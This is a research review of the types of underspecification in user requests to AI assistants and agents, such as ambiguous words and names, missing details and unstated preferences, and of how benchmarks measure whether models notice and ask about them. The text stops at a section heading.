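# Types of underspecification in user task requests and how detectable each is

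## What a request can leave open, and what counts as noticing

A request to an AI system is underspecified when it leaves open something that affects what the right result would be. The gap may be a word with two senses, a name that fits two people, a missing date, or a purpose the user has not worked out. People leave such gaps whenever they talk to each other, usually without trouble, because the listener shares the situation and can fill in the rest or ask. The term comes from linguistics, where it covers expressions that need context before they have one definite meaning (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, 2026).

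A language model has less context for interpreting a request than a colleague does. It may have only the text of the request, or the text plus any files and contact lists the surrounding software has loaded. When a chatbot guesses wrong, the user gets a wrong answer, but an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) can email a document to the wrong person, and a clarifying question afterwards can't undo that.

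### One request, several gaps

A user types "Move Friday's review with Sam and send him the report" to an office assistant with access to a calendar, email and a file store. Nearly every part of this ordinary-looking instruction can be open.

A request has *lexical ambiguity* when a word or name in it has more than one meaning that fits. "Review" is an example if Friday's calendar holds both a code review and a performance review. A request has *referential ambiguity* when a pronoun, name or description in it could point to more than one thing or person. "Sam" is an example if the contact list holds two people called Sam, and so is "him" unless only one of them is a man. "The report" is ambiguous in the same way if the folder contains three reports. Names are a borderline case between the two types. Anyone who follows both American football and baseball can see that "the Giants" is ambiguous,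 much like a word with two senses, but noticing that "Sam" is ambiguous requires looking at this user's contacts.

The request gives no new time. This is a *missing task detail*, an omitted fact or value that is needed to do the task, such as a date or an input file.

An *unstated preference* is something the user already wants from the result but did not mention, and the task can be completed without it. For example, if the user dislikes meetings before ten but has never told the assistant, the assistant might schedule one for 8:30, which would complete the task but annoy the user.

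Suppose the report contains salary figures for the whole team, and the user assumes those will stay inside the personnel department. This is an *unstated restriction*, a limit on what the agent may do or access that the user expects but did not state. Unlike missing a preference, breaking a restriction can do harm even when the meeting is in the right place and the right Sam has the right report. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 48 agent tasks with parts of the instructions blurred or removed, therefore scores completing the task and respecting its limits separately.

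Last, the user may not know what the review is for. It went into the calendar because one seemed due, and the user can't say whether it should come before or after the product release, or whether Sam's manager needs to be there. An *unformed goal* is one the user has not yet settled, so there is no correct answer for the assistant to ask for. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an essay in a "unique tone", cannot say which tone when the assistant asks, and finds out only by rejecting one draft as too emotional and the next as too distant.

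An unstated preference and an unformed goal can produce identically worded requests. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, distinguishes three cases in which a user leaves out a detail. Either any reasonable choice will do, the user has an answer in mind but has not conveyed it, or the user cares about the detail but will form an answer on seeing some alternatives. A choice between two equally good meeting rooms is the first case, so it falls outside underspecification. A user who dislikes early meetings already has that preference in mind, while one who requests a review without having settled its purpose has yet to form an answer. The obvious way to tell these last two cases apart is to ask, since a user with a preference can usually state it. However, a user in a hurry may also reply "not sure" about something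 they would recognise at once.

### Where the evidence of a gap lies

To notice a gap, the assistant needs something to notice it by, and the types differ in where that something is.

| Type | In the Friday request | Where the evidence usually lies |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical ambiguity | "Review": code or performance | The words, checked against the calendar |
| Referential ambiguity | Two people called Sam | The surroundings: contacts, files |
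| Missing task detail | No new time | A required field in the calendar tool |
| Unstated restriction | Salary figures in the report | The surroundings (a label on the folder, a policy), or only the user's head |
| Unstated preference | No meetings before ten | The user's history, or only the user's head |
| Unformed goal | What the review is for | Nowhere yet |

The six types describe what the missing information would do for the task, and the same information can appear in different places. *AM-Bench* (Huang and colleagues) classifies a fact by its role, whether it appears in the request, the guidance given to the agent, a tool's description or a tool's output. For example, if a request omits a meeting time, a calendar program that requires one exposes the gap as an empty field, while a program that fills in "same time next week" by default hides it.

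Whether an assistant can notice a gap also depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model context and tools and runs its actions. If the harness does not load the contact list, the assistant has no sign that there are two Sams until it searches for one. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on gaps of this kind, where a search at some step of a longer task returns several candidates. The agents almost never asked the user a question before their first search. Searching first is sensible when the search can reveal the gap, but no amount of searching will reveal a preference that exists only in the user's head.

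### Two words that authors use differently

Researchers have no agreed vocabulary for what a request leaves open. Tang, Soulier and Guigue (2025), in *Clarifying Ambiguities*, note that there is no widely accepted taxonomy and use "ambiguity" for the whole field. They sort search queries by whether the system should next settle on a meaning, widen the query or narrow it. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle use "underspecified" for the whole field and sort by linguistic cause: a missing component, an undetermined word or reference, an undetermined perspective or level of detail, or an undetermined standard or preference.

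Other papers define ambiguity and underspecification separately. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments remove information from long agent tasks, calls a request semantically ambiguous when it has several valid readings, and underspecified when it lacks critical information and cannot be solved without it.

The distinction between missing information and ambiguity is intuitive but hard to apply. "Who was the president?" lacks a year, but Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, list it as a type of ambiguity because each year yields a complete question with its own answer. Pu and colleagues' table of kinds of missing information includes "Send the report to the team", even though the open question is which team is meant. Whether a gap looks like missing information or ambiguity seems to depend on whether the possible answers are in view. A meeting request without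 a time is missing information, but once the calendar shows two free slots, it has two possible readings.

This report therefore uses "underspecification" for all six types and "ambiguity" only in the names of the lexical and referential types. Where a cited paper uses different terms, the report keeps the paper's numbers but substitutes these names.

Real requests often mix types. The question in the title of Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle leaves open which championship, what "richest" means, and when. The dataset's answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, compared the first and last versions of questions that three junior researchers put to a research agent over two weeks. In 176 cases the last version added information, and in 21% of those it added more than one kind. The sample is small. The method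 also counts only the gaps that users went on to fill, so the share of mixed requests is probably higher. An assistant can notice one gap in a mixed request and miss another, for example by asking "Which Sam?" and then booking 8:30 as soon as it gets an answer.

### Four things that studies call detection

Published figures for "detecting" underspecification measure at least four different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on the next.

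*Recognition* means that the model says a request is underspecified when it is asked to judge the request. *Asking* means that the model puts a clarifying question to the user without being told to look for gaps. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of short factual questions, and had them label each one ambiguous or not. Most models often labeled the ambiguous questions correctly, in many cases 60–80% of the time. When the same models were told to answer the same questions, they typically did so more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on about 5% of the ambiguous questions at best. The prompt called for an answer, which justifies some of the drop from recognition to asking, but the drop is still very large. The models are old by now (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest), but the study's design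 is still the clearest illustration of the difference between recognition and asking.

A model's reasoning can mention a gap in the request that the model never raises with the user. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) gave data-science agents tables with two equally plausible columns to predict and told them to predict "value". Some agents acknowledged the problem in their reasoning traces, but at most 4% of final answers flagged it in a form the user could act on. The agents went ahead with a *default reading*, the interpretation a model adopts when it does not notice or does not raise the gap.

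An agent can also ask the wrong question. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, lists generic queries such as "Can you provide more details?" among the agents' main failures, along with silent assumptions and invented constraints ("I will assume the data is sorted"). A study that only counts questions would give a generic query full credit. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) is stricter and counts a clarification only if the agent has not yet changed anything, ends on a question, and mentions details that tell at least two candidates apart. By that rule, agents clarified in 56.8% of 495 runs on ambiguous tasks, and in 38.8% they made a change before asking.

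Tao and colleagues score separately how often a model's questions target the real gap in the request. Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 questions per task, and 94.7% of them targeted the gap. MiniMax-M2.7 asked 0.61 per task, and 78.6% of them did. Choosing the right question and recognizing when to ask one seem to be separate skills, although Qwen3.6-Max's percentage is based on only about fifteen questions across 211 tasks.

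Many benchmarks ultimately report whether the agent got the task right, which is a poor proxy for noticing what the request left open. If a request mentions Sam and there are two Sams, an agent that picks one at random is right half the time. In tests by Tao and colleagues, agents that guessed after little or no searching, without asking a question, still passed 56.5% of the ambiguous steps on average, compared with 93.4% for agents that searched and then asked. The data-science agents of Stoisser and colleagues chose the intended column without any help in 26–55% of runs. Background knowledge also inflates success rates. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point to a medical test on which a mid-sized model answers 60–70% of cases correctly from deliberately incomplete information. They therefore score whether the facts the model collected determine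 the answer, regardless of what the model then answers.

Task success can also understate how often agents notice that a request is underspecified. In *AM-Bench*, no one answers the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stops to ask doesn't finish its task and is scored as a failure. Other experiments use a *simulated user*, a language model that answers the agent's questions from a brief the agent can't see. This removes the penalty for stopping to ask, but the result then depends partly on how readily the simulated user shares information.

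### Hits, false alarms and the mix of requests

Recognition and asking are both yes-or-no decisions about each request, so two numbers can describe how well an assistant makes them. The *hit rate* is the share of underspecified requests that the assistant flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of clear requests that it wrongly flags. If an assistant flags 80 of 100 underspecified requests and 40 of 100 clear ones, its hit rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 40%. It judged 80 underspecified and 60 clear requests correctly, so its accuracy is 140 out of 200, or 70%.

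A hit rate means little on its own, since an assistant that questions every request scores 100%. *CLEAT* (2026), a paper on training agents to ask for clarification, reports that methods with similar ask rates on vague instructions can differ greatly in accuracy when vague and clear instructions are combined, so the difference must come from the clear ones.

Differences in how often models flag ambiguity do not always reflect differences in ability. In Su and Cardie's labelling test, GPT-4 was right on about 90% of the clear questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones, while most other models had the opposite tendency and called many clear questions ambiguous. Prompt wording shifts this tendency. When Stoisser and colleagues encouraged agents to ask questions, the agents also asked on fully specified tasks. When the prompt discouraged questions, GPT-5.4 asked about none of the tasks that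 lacked a scoring metric. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which under the discouraging prompt asked on 94% of the tasks with two candidate columns and on none of the clear versions.

Another problem with accuracy is that it depends on the mix of clear and open requests. The same assistant, with the same 80% and 40% figures, would have a different accuracy if clear requests outnumbered open ones four to one.

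| Mix | Accuracy of this assistant | Accuracy of one that never flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 open, 100 clear | 70% | 50% | 67% |
| 100 open, 400 clear | 64% | 80% | 33% |

In the second row, the assistant is correct on 80 open and 240 clear requests, or 320 out of 500. An assistant that never flags a request is correct on all 400 clear ones, so its accuracy is 16 points higher. In general, if a share *p* of requests is open, accuracy equals *p* × hit rate + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false alarm rate), and an assistant that never flags scores 1 − *p*. Flagging improves on that score only when the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*. With four clear requests for every open one, that ratio must be above 4, so an assistant with an 80% hit rate has to keep its false alarm rate below 20%.

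It is uncertain how common open requests are. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle ran an automatic classifier over four sets of benchmark questions, and it labeled between 15.9% and 53.4% of the questions in each set as underspecified. The classifier agreed with expert labels 77% of the time. The low figure is less reliable than the high one because a false alarm rate of 10% would by itself produce more than half of it.

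Many papers report F1 to avoid this problem. F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the share of flags that are right, so an assistant that never asks scores zero. Tao and colleagues count a hit only if the question addresses the real gap. In their results, Qwen3.6-Max, which hardly ever asks, has a detection accuracy of 51.5% but an F1 of 16.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro has 69.8% and 64.5%. But F1 also depends on the mix of requests. In the table, it falls from 0.73 to 0.47 between the first and second rows, even though the assistant is the same. The hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same, so they are better for comparing studies that report both.

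The hit rate can be broken down by type of underspecification, but the false-alarm rate can't, because clear requests have no type. A single overall hit rate may hide large differences between types. For example, if a fifth of the underspecified requests leave only a preference unstated, an assistant with an 80% hit rate may be catching every ambiguous name and missing date but none of the unstated preferences.

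## Words and names with several meanings: tests on short questions

Lexical ambiguity is the easiest type of underspecification to test, because most of the evidence for it is in the words themselves. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is the capital of Georgia?", whose answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. A researcher needs only a list of such questions and a label for each, without any calendar, contact list or simulated user. Most test results therefore come from short factual questions, where a wrong guess does little harm, and they may not carry over to requests that an agent acts on.

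### Comparing types in an early benchmark

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, collected about 12,000 queries, nearly half of them ambiguous, and sorted the ambiguous ones into eight categories. For the lexical category, they took names shared by several things and words used in puns, and had GPT-4 write a question around each, plus a clear version. For example, "Tell me about the source of Nile" could refer to the river's origin or to a board game.

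The five tested models are from the generation of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the scores are out of date. The benchmark still matters because many later papers reuse its categories and because its results by type are easy to misread.

The prompt let each model either answer or ask, and the reply had to begin with "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". This measures something between recognition and asking, since the model doesn't have to judge the query but is reminded that it may ask. The table below shows the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the paper calls ChatGPT, with two worked examples in the prompt.

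| What is open | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy of always answering | Hit rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word or name | 58.75 | 58.06 | 50 | 17.5 |
| A pronoun | 50.75 | 49.32 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Personal details | 68.77 | 57.48 | 80 | 18 |
| Time | 65.00 | 45.66 | 80 | 0 |
| Place | 63.10 | 45.24 | 80 | −10 |
| Other task details | 65.40 | 50.54 | 80 | 2 |

(The remaining two categories, invented entities and self-contradictory instructions, fall outside the six types in this report.)

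Accuracy is higher on missing details than on ambiguous words, but this doesn't show that missing details are easier to notice, because the categories have different mixes of queries. The tests on words and pronouns each have 200 ambiguous and 200 clear queries, while each missing-detail category has 200 ambiguous and 800 clear ones. A model that never asked for clarification would score 80% on a missing-detail category. Zhang and colleagues describe ChatGPT's performance on missing details as excellent, but its 65% on missing times is 15 points below that baseline.

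The F1 scores don't solve the problem. Each one averages a score for spotting ambiguous queries with a score for spotting clear ones, so a model that always answers gets about 44 on the missing-detail categories, close to ChatGPT's score for missing places.

A fairer comparison subtracts the false alarm rate from the hit rate. The result is zero for a model that asks at random, whatever the mix. When the two kinds of query are equally common, the difference is twice the accuracy minus 100. In the missing-detail rows, only one pair of rates fits both the accuracy and the F1. Missing times, for example, imply 49 hits out of 200 and 199 false alarms out of 800, or a hit rate of 24.5% and a false alarm rate of 24.9%. (This uses the F1 of 49.66 from the paper's appendix. The 45.66 in its main results looks like a misprint, because all four missing-detail categories share the same clear queries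 and the other three also imply about 199 false alarms.)

By this measure, ChatGPT had some ability to notice ambiguous words and missing personal details, but almost none to notice missing times. The result for personal details is doubtful because one of the two worked examples in the published prompt is a request for Mother's Day gift ideas, followed by a question about the mother's interests, and the category contains requests such as "Suggest me some gifts for my mother". The ranking of types also depends at least as much on the prompt as on the types. Without the examples, the difference for personal details falls to 11 points and the one for missing times rises to 24. When the prompt has no examples but requires the model to analyse the query for ambiguity first, the difference for words and names rises to 48 points (an accuracy of 74%) and the one for missing times falls to 1.

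Zhang and colleagues also had people rate the clarifying questions. Under the best prompt, raters found 53% of ChatGPT's questions helpful. The researchers sorted 400 unhelpful ones, 50 from each category, by what had gone wrong. For missing details, the most common fault was asking about the wrong thing, at 52% of failures on average. For ambiguous words and pronouns, the questions were mostly too vague or asked for something the query had already made clear. For example, the intended question for "What is the impact of being thrown?" was whether "thrown" meant hurled through the air or confused, but ChatGPT asked "Being thrown in what context or situation?" That question may show that the model detected a gap, but it leaves the user to work out the two readings.

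The example also shows a weakness of the test. Few people would type that question, or another query in the set, "What are some common symptoms of someone who is moped?" Anyone asking about the source of the Nile almost certainly means the river, but the labels record only whether a second meaning exists, not how likely it is. A model that sensibly takes the obvious reading therefore counts as having missed the ambiguity.

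### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

AmbigQA avoids contrived wording because its questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real searches. Annotators listed the different answers each question could have and rewrote ambiguous questions into one specific question per reading. As the previous section described, Su and Cardie's models rarely asked about these questions, even though they could often label them ambiguous. The results for the 425 clear questions in the sample of 1,000 complicate this difference between labeling and asking. The table shows five of the ten models.

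| Model | Labels ambiguous questions ambiguous | Labels clear questions ambiguous | Asks on ambiguous questions | Asks on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the largest gap between hit rate and false alarm rate, at only 24 points, and Qwen2.5-14B can hardly distinguish the two kinds of question. GPT-4.1 labelled 52% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, although the annotators had written them to have a single reading. The labelling prompt probably encouraged this. It told the model that it was an expert on ambiguity, and its definition of an ambiguous question included any that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts",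 which is true of almost any short question if one looks hard enough.

So the title *Knowing but Not Showing* somewhat overstates what the models know. The stronger models still show a gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it. GPT-4.1 separates ambiguous from clear questions by 24 points when labelling them, but by only 0.3 points when asking for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification the most, but did so slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, so its asking isn't evidence that it noticed ambiguity.

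The models asked clarifying questions even less often when they were given retrieved Wikipedia passages. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. In the labelling task, GPT-4o's hit rate fell from 80% to 62% and its false alarm rate from 62% to 36%. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act mainly as a cue that the question has an answer. If they are right, an assistant that searches before replying may be less likely to ask what the user meant, even when the search results cover several meanings.

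Su and Cardie attribute the gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it to the reward in training. Developers train models to produce responses that human raters judge helpful, so if raters prefer answers to clarifying questions, a model learns to answer whether or not it can tell that the question is ambiguous. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their results have at least two other possible explanations. The prompt asked for an answer, and the questions were trivia, where guesses are often right and wrong ones do little harm.

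Researchers could test the reward explanation by giving a model the same questions just before and just after training on raters' preferences. If the explanation is right, labelling should stay about the same while asking becomes rarer. To rule out other differences between training stages, they could also train copies of one model, varying only the reward for a well-placed clarifying question.

### Disagreement over what counts as ambiguous

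Su and Cardie also looked at the reasons models gave when they correctly labelled a question ambiguous. They used GPT-5 to sort these reasons into types, then compared the result with how people classified the questions. Nearly all the models cited people or things sharing a name too often, and unclear scope too rarely. An example of unclear scope is "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. The comparison leaves out ambiguous questions that a model failed to flag, so it can't show whether models miss more scope questions than name questions.

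It is also debatable whether scope questions of this kind are ambiguous. Lee and colleagues propose that a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one interpretation. Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict in this sense. AmbigQA labels "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" ambiguous because annotators answered with a peak, a state and a country, although all three answers are true of the same tree. Using their rule, Lee and colleagues relabelled 206 AmbigQA questions as clear that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous.

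The rule is useful for deciding when to ask. An assistant can name the peak, the state and the country in one sentence, so it doesn't need to ask which the user wanted. The same goes for a short answer about where the First World War was fought. Some of the models' apparent neglect of scope may therefore be a difference over definitions. But the rule works less well for longer tasks. A one-page overview of the war and a study of one battle don't contradict each other, yet a user who needed one would have little use for the other.

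Shared names remain hard under the stricter definition. Lee and colleagues built a set of 4,703 queries and separated those that look incomplete, such as "what is the", from well-formed ones with conflicting readings. Of the 737 well-formed ambiguous queries, 317 came from a collection of questions about shared names. They gave Qwen2.5-14B the definitions, prompted it to reason step by step, and supplied background passages where they had them. It scored an F1 of 96 on the incomplete queries and 59 on the well-formed ambiguous ones. Llama 2 7B scored 80 and 36. Both models are old, but the reason for the difference should apply to newer ones too. The wording alone shows that a query is incomplete, while detecting the ambiguity in "Georgia" requires knowledge that the name refers to both a country and a US state.

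### When the prompt offers the option of asking

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed results by type for models from 2025. The researchers wrote or collected 85 queries for each of 12 kinds of ambiguity, gave them to ten models, and told the models to answer clear requests and ask about unclear ones. As in *CLAMBER*, each reply had to begin by stating whether it was an answer or a clarifying question. The table gives the share of opening queries on which the model asked a question.

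| Model | Word with two senses | Shared name or term | Time | Place | Scope | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 62% | 100% | 61% | 64% | 100% |
| o3 | 91% | 74% | 78% | 65% | 28% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 78% | 84% | 69% | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 65% | 78% | 62% | 27% | 98% |
| Average of all ten models | 76% | 60% | 81% | 64% | 54% | 96% |

All ten models asked for clarification less often about shared names than about words with two senses. The examples suggest that this is because a shared name can have one obvious meaning. "Please tell me about the seal" could refer to the animal or the stamp, and neither is the obvious reading. But a model can easily take "Who is the real Spider-Man?" to be about the comic-book character and overlook the actors. If this is the cause, models will do worst on names with one famous bearer, which is also where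 guessing is most often right.

The near-perfect scores for goals come from requests like "Help me write a report", where the user presumably knows what kind of report they need. This report classes most of these as missing task details or unstated preferences, so the scores are weak evidence about goals that users have not yet formed. The low scores for scope are partly a matter of taste, since a general overview is a reasonable reply to "Tell me about quantum computing".

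The asking rates are far above the 5% in Su and Cardie's experiment, but progress alone doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-4.1 appears in both studies. It asked for clarification on 0.3% of the AmbigQA questions when the prompt called for an answer, and on 79% of the ambiguous words when the prompt offered a choice. The queries also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the prompt's effect. However, the wording of the queries is unlikely to account for most of such a large difference, which supports the simpler explanation that models follow the prompt's instructions.

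A bigger problem is that every opening query is ambiguous, so a model that always asked for clarification would score 100%. Language models told to write ambiguous requests also produced about 95% of the queries, which probably makes the ambiguity more obvious than in real requests.

The closest measure of false alarms is how often models ask again on the next turn, after a simulated user has supplied precise details and the model is supposed to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 37% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 49%, so both often asked again. GPT-4.1 answered 69% of the time. Some of these second questions may have been reasonable, but the high scores on opening queries are clearly due in part to a general readiness to ask.

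A high score on opening queries can be misleading. Qwen2.5-7B asked for clarification on 87% of them, better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or o3, and answered 97% of the time after a precise reply. But when the user's reply was vague, it asked again only 37% of the time, and by the third turn it chose correctly in 21% of cases. The most likely explanation is that the model asks once and then answers, largely regardless of the user's reply.

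### Knowing the senses of a word

Research on word meaning suggests that when a model fails to notice that a common word is ambiguous, the reason is rarely that it doesn't know one of the senses. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on two old tasks from computational linguistics. In word sense disambiguation (WSD), a model gets one sentence and picks the sense of a given word from a list. In the word-in-context task (WiC), it gets two sentences containing the same word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both.

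When the models were given a list of senses and prompted to reason first, they picked the right sense of a word 92.7% of the time on average. With the same list, they correctly judged whether two uses of a word had the same sense 84.9% of the time, but without it, the average fell to 78.5%. These figures are for broad distinctions, such as between a river bank and a financial bank. With the finer distinctions of a dictionary, the average on the comparison task never exceeded 72%.

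The models tended to mistake small differences in use for differences in meaning. In the broad version, they recognised different meanings about 94% of the time but matching meanings only 56–74% of the time, depending on the prompt. One model, for instance, separated "club" as a social or sporting body from "club" as a body that makes administrative decisions, but the people who labelled the data treated both as one sense, an organised group.

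Zhou and colleagues had people review a sample of the model's supposed errors. The reviewers judged the model correct in 39 of 120 cases on the broad version and 76 of 140 on the fine version. The low scores therefore partly reflect unclear boundaries between senses.

In every sentence of both tasks, the context settles what the word means, so a model could score perfectly and still fail to detect when two meanings fit. But the results do help explain the false alarms on AmbigQA, because models that draw overly fine distinctions between meanings will also find second readings in clear questions. They seem to distinguish the senses well enough but to be worse at identifying which differences matter to the person asking.

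That also makes the presence of a word with several senses a poor warning sign. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined 369,837 questions from 13 datasets in *What Makes a Good Query?*. They used a language model to mark each question's features, had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of the question, and graded its risk by how many answers were wrong. Words with several senses multiplied the odds of a higher risk grade by only 1.10, after allowing for the other features, while a lack of specificity multiplied them by 2.38.

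This result is a correlation, and because the datasets have fixed correct answers, it measures wrong answers rather than missed chances to ask for clarification. But the small effect makes sense, because most common English words have several meanings and the rest of the sentence nearly always settles which one applies. A detector that flagged such words would therefore produce mostly false alarms.

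### What newer models know

Few published tests of lexical ambiguity cover models released in 2026. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent AmbigQA results, for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The paper doesn't break these results down by type, so they can't show whether the newer models handle shared names better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or o3 did.

Tang and colleagues point out that a model may be able to answer only one of a question's readings. The answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They gave models specific versions of each question and checked whether they reliably produced the right answers. Larger models could answer more of the readings, but even the strongest fell well short of answering them all.

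Tang and colleagues then asked each model to list all plausible answers to the original question and compared the list with the readings the model had shown knowledge of. On 100 questions with carefully checked labels, GPT-5.5 scored an average F1 of 68, against 23 for the small model Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.5 scored only 47 on the standard AmbigQA labels, which they attribute largely to annotation errors. A recent model can therefore list many of the alternatives it has shown knowledge of when asked directly. The experiment doesn't measure how often it would mention them to a user who simply wanted an answer.

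Limited knowledge may also partly explain why models in older results didn't point out ambiguity. In Su and Cardie's experiment, GPT-4.1 correctly answered every specific version of an ambiguous question in only 21% of cases. For many of the others, it may have known only one answer. But a model that knows there are two *Jungle Book* films can ask which one the user means even if it doesn't know who was in them, so limited knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

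Tang and colleagues propose that a model should ask when it knows several answers, answer when it knows one, and decline when it knows none. This is a reasonable description of what a model can act on, but the question is just as ambiguous for the user when the model has only one reading. Someone who wants to know about the 1967 film would be told "Scarlett Johansson" with no warning that there was another possibility. Checking the model's uncertainty would not help, because it has no second answer. Retrieved text could supply the missing reading, but when Su and Cardie gave their ten models Wikipedia passages, the share of ambiguous questions labelled correctly rose for four models and fell for six.

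## Pronouns and descriptions that fit more than one thing

Whether a pronoun or description is ambiguous depends on what else it could refer to. "She" may be ambiguous in a sentence about two women, and "the old report" is ambiguous if the folder contains two old reports. To notice referential ambiguity, a model has to find the candidates and then check whether anything favours one of them. Tests on single sentences give the model every candidate, so they measure only the second step, while agents have to do both.

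### Pronouns in a single sentence

*CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg et al., 2025) tested models on AmbiCoref, a set of 1,930 sentences that each mention two people and then use a pronoun. In 962 of them, the wording favours one reading, as in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", where "he" is almost certainly Matthew. The other 968 have no favoured reading. In "Ruth told the aunt that she baffled the granddaughter", for example, "she" could be either Ruth or the aunt.

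Each sentence came with a question about who the pronoun referred to. The researchers either asked the question alone or added a line about ambiguity, and which line they added made a very large difference to the results.

| Who answered, and how they were asked | Flags ambiguous sentences | Resolves clear sentences | Sum of the two, minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain question | 22.86% | 87.70% | 11 |
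| GPT-4o, told to answer "Ambiguous" if it finds the question ambiguous | 83.37% | 41.93% | 25 |
| GPT-4o, told to stop and consider whether there is enough context | 89.74% | 37.28% | 27 |
| GPT-4o, asked whether "the ambiguity here" can be resolved | 99.55% | 5.23% | 5 |
| o3, told to answer "Ambiguous" if it finds the question ambiguous | 73.17% | 41.55% | 15 |
| o3, told to stop and consider whether there is enough context | 84.47% | 36.04% | 21 |
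| People | 78.47% | 76.77% | 55 |

A model that fails to resolve a clear sentence has either called it ambiguous or named the wrong person. Its false alarm rate is therefore at most 100 minus the percentage of clear sentences it resolves, and the last column gives the smallest possible difference between its hit rate and false alarm rate.

Most of the differences in the table reflect how willing the model is to say "ambiguous". From the first row to the second, GPT-4o's hit rate rises by 60 points, but its score on clear sentences falls by 46. If the added instruction had mainly helped the model distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear ones, its score on clear sentences would have stayed about the same. The last column rises from 11 to 25, so GPT-4o had some ability to distinguish them that the plain question didn't reveal. The wording with the highest hit rate assumes that an ambiguity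 exists, and GPT-4o accepted that assumption for nearly every sentence, clear or not.

Shore and colleagues present this as a trade-off between resolving references and detecting ambiguity, and they suspect that training that rewards confident guesses causes it. But when any imperfect detector flags more sentences, it catches more ambiguous ones and also raises more false alarms, so the pattern alone is weak evidence about training. The finding that needs explaining is the models' poor ability to tell ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones.

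The models may not be much worse at this than people. The human volunteers chose from five answers, including "definitely" or "probably" one person and "mostly ambiguous". A "probably" counted as noticing the ambiguity in ambiguous sentences, but it also counted as resolving the reference in clear ones if it named the favoured person, so people got credit for the same hesitant answer on both. If only "definitely" counts on clear sentences, people's score on them falls from 76.77% to 50.94%, and their figure in the last column falls from 55 to 29, just above GPT-4o's best result. The many hesitant answers also suggest that the "clear" sentences aren't very clear.

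The experiment also covers only GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and, on two of the prompts, the reasoning model o3. Its sentences come from templates and have no surrounding text. The effect of an instruction varied by model and task. The instruction that took GPT-4o to 83% took Llama to only 5.5%, and with the same instruction GPT-4o flagged none of 62 ambiguous items from a different task (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). These results are therefore better evidence that prompts move the threshold than of how far they move it. They do fit the near-zero result for pronouns that *CLAMBER* reported for an older model.

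The form of the question can change small models' answers just as much. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) uses sentences such as "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it", where "it" could be the engine, the boxcar, or the train they form together. When asked whether "it" was ambiguous, Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered yes every time. When asked to pick a referent from a list, they rarely chose the option "any of the above objects". When asked to list every possible referent, Aya named only one of the two objects, and Qwen named both about half the time.

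The models correctly labelled the pronoun unambiguous in 97.7% of control sentences, so they weren't simply agreeing with the question. But the controls were easy sentences such as "The chef prepared the dish and served it", which contains only one thing to serve. On the harder question of whether "it" could be the train, both models answered yes about 60% of the time, and Aya did so about as often when the engineer had *detached* the engine. Aya's answers seem to have depended more on the train being mentioned than on what happened to it. Dang and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so it is unclear how unusual the models' inconsistency is.

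### Conversations in which an answer can cover both readings

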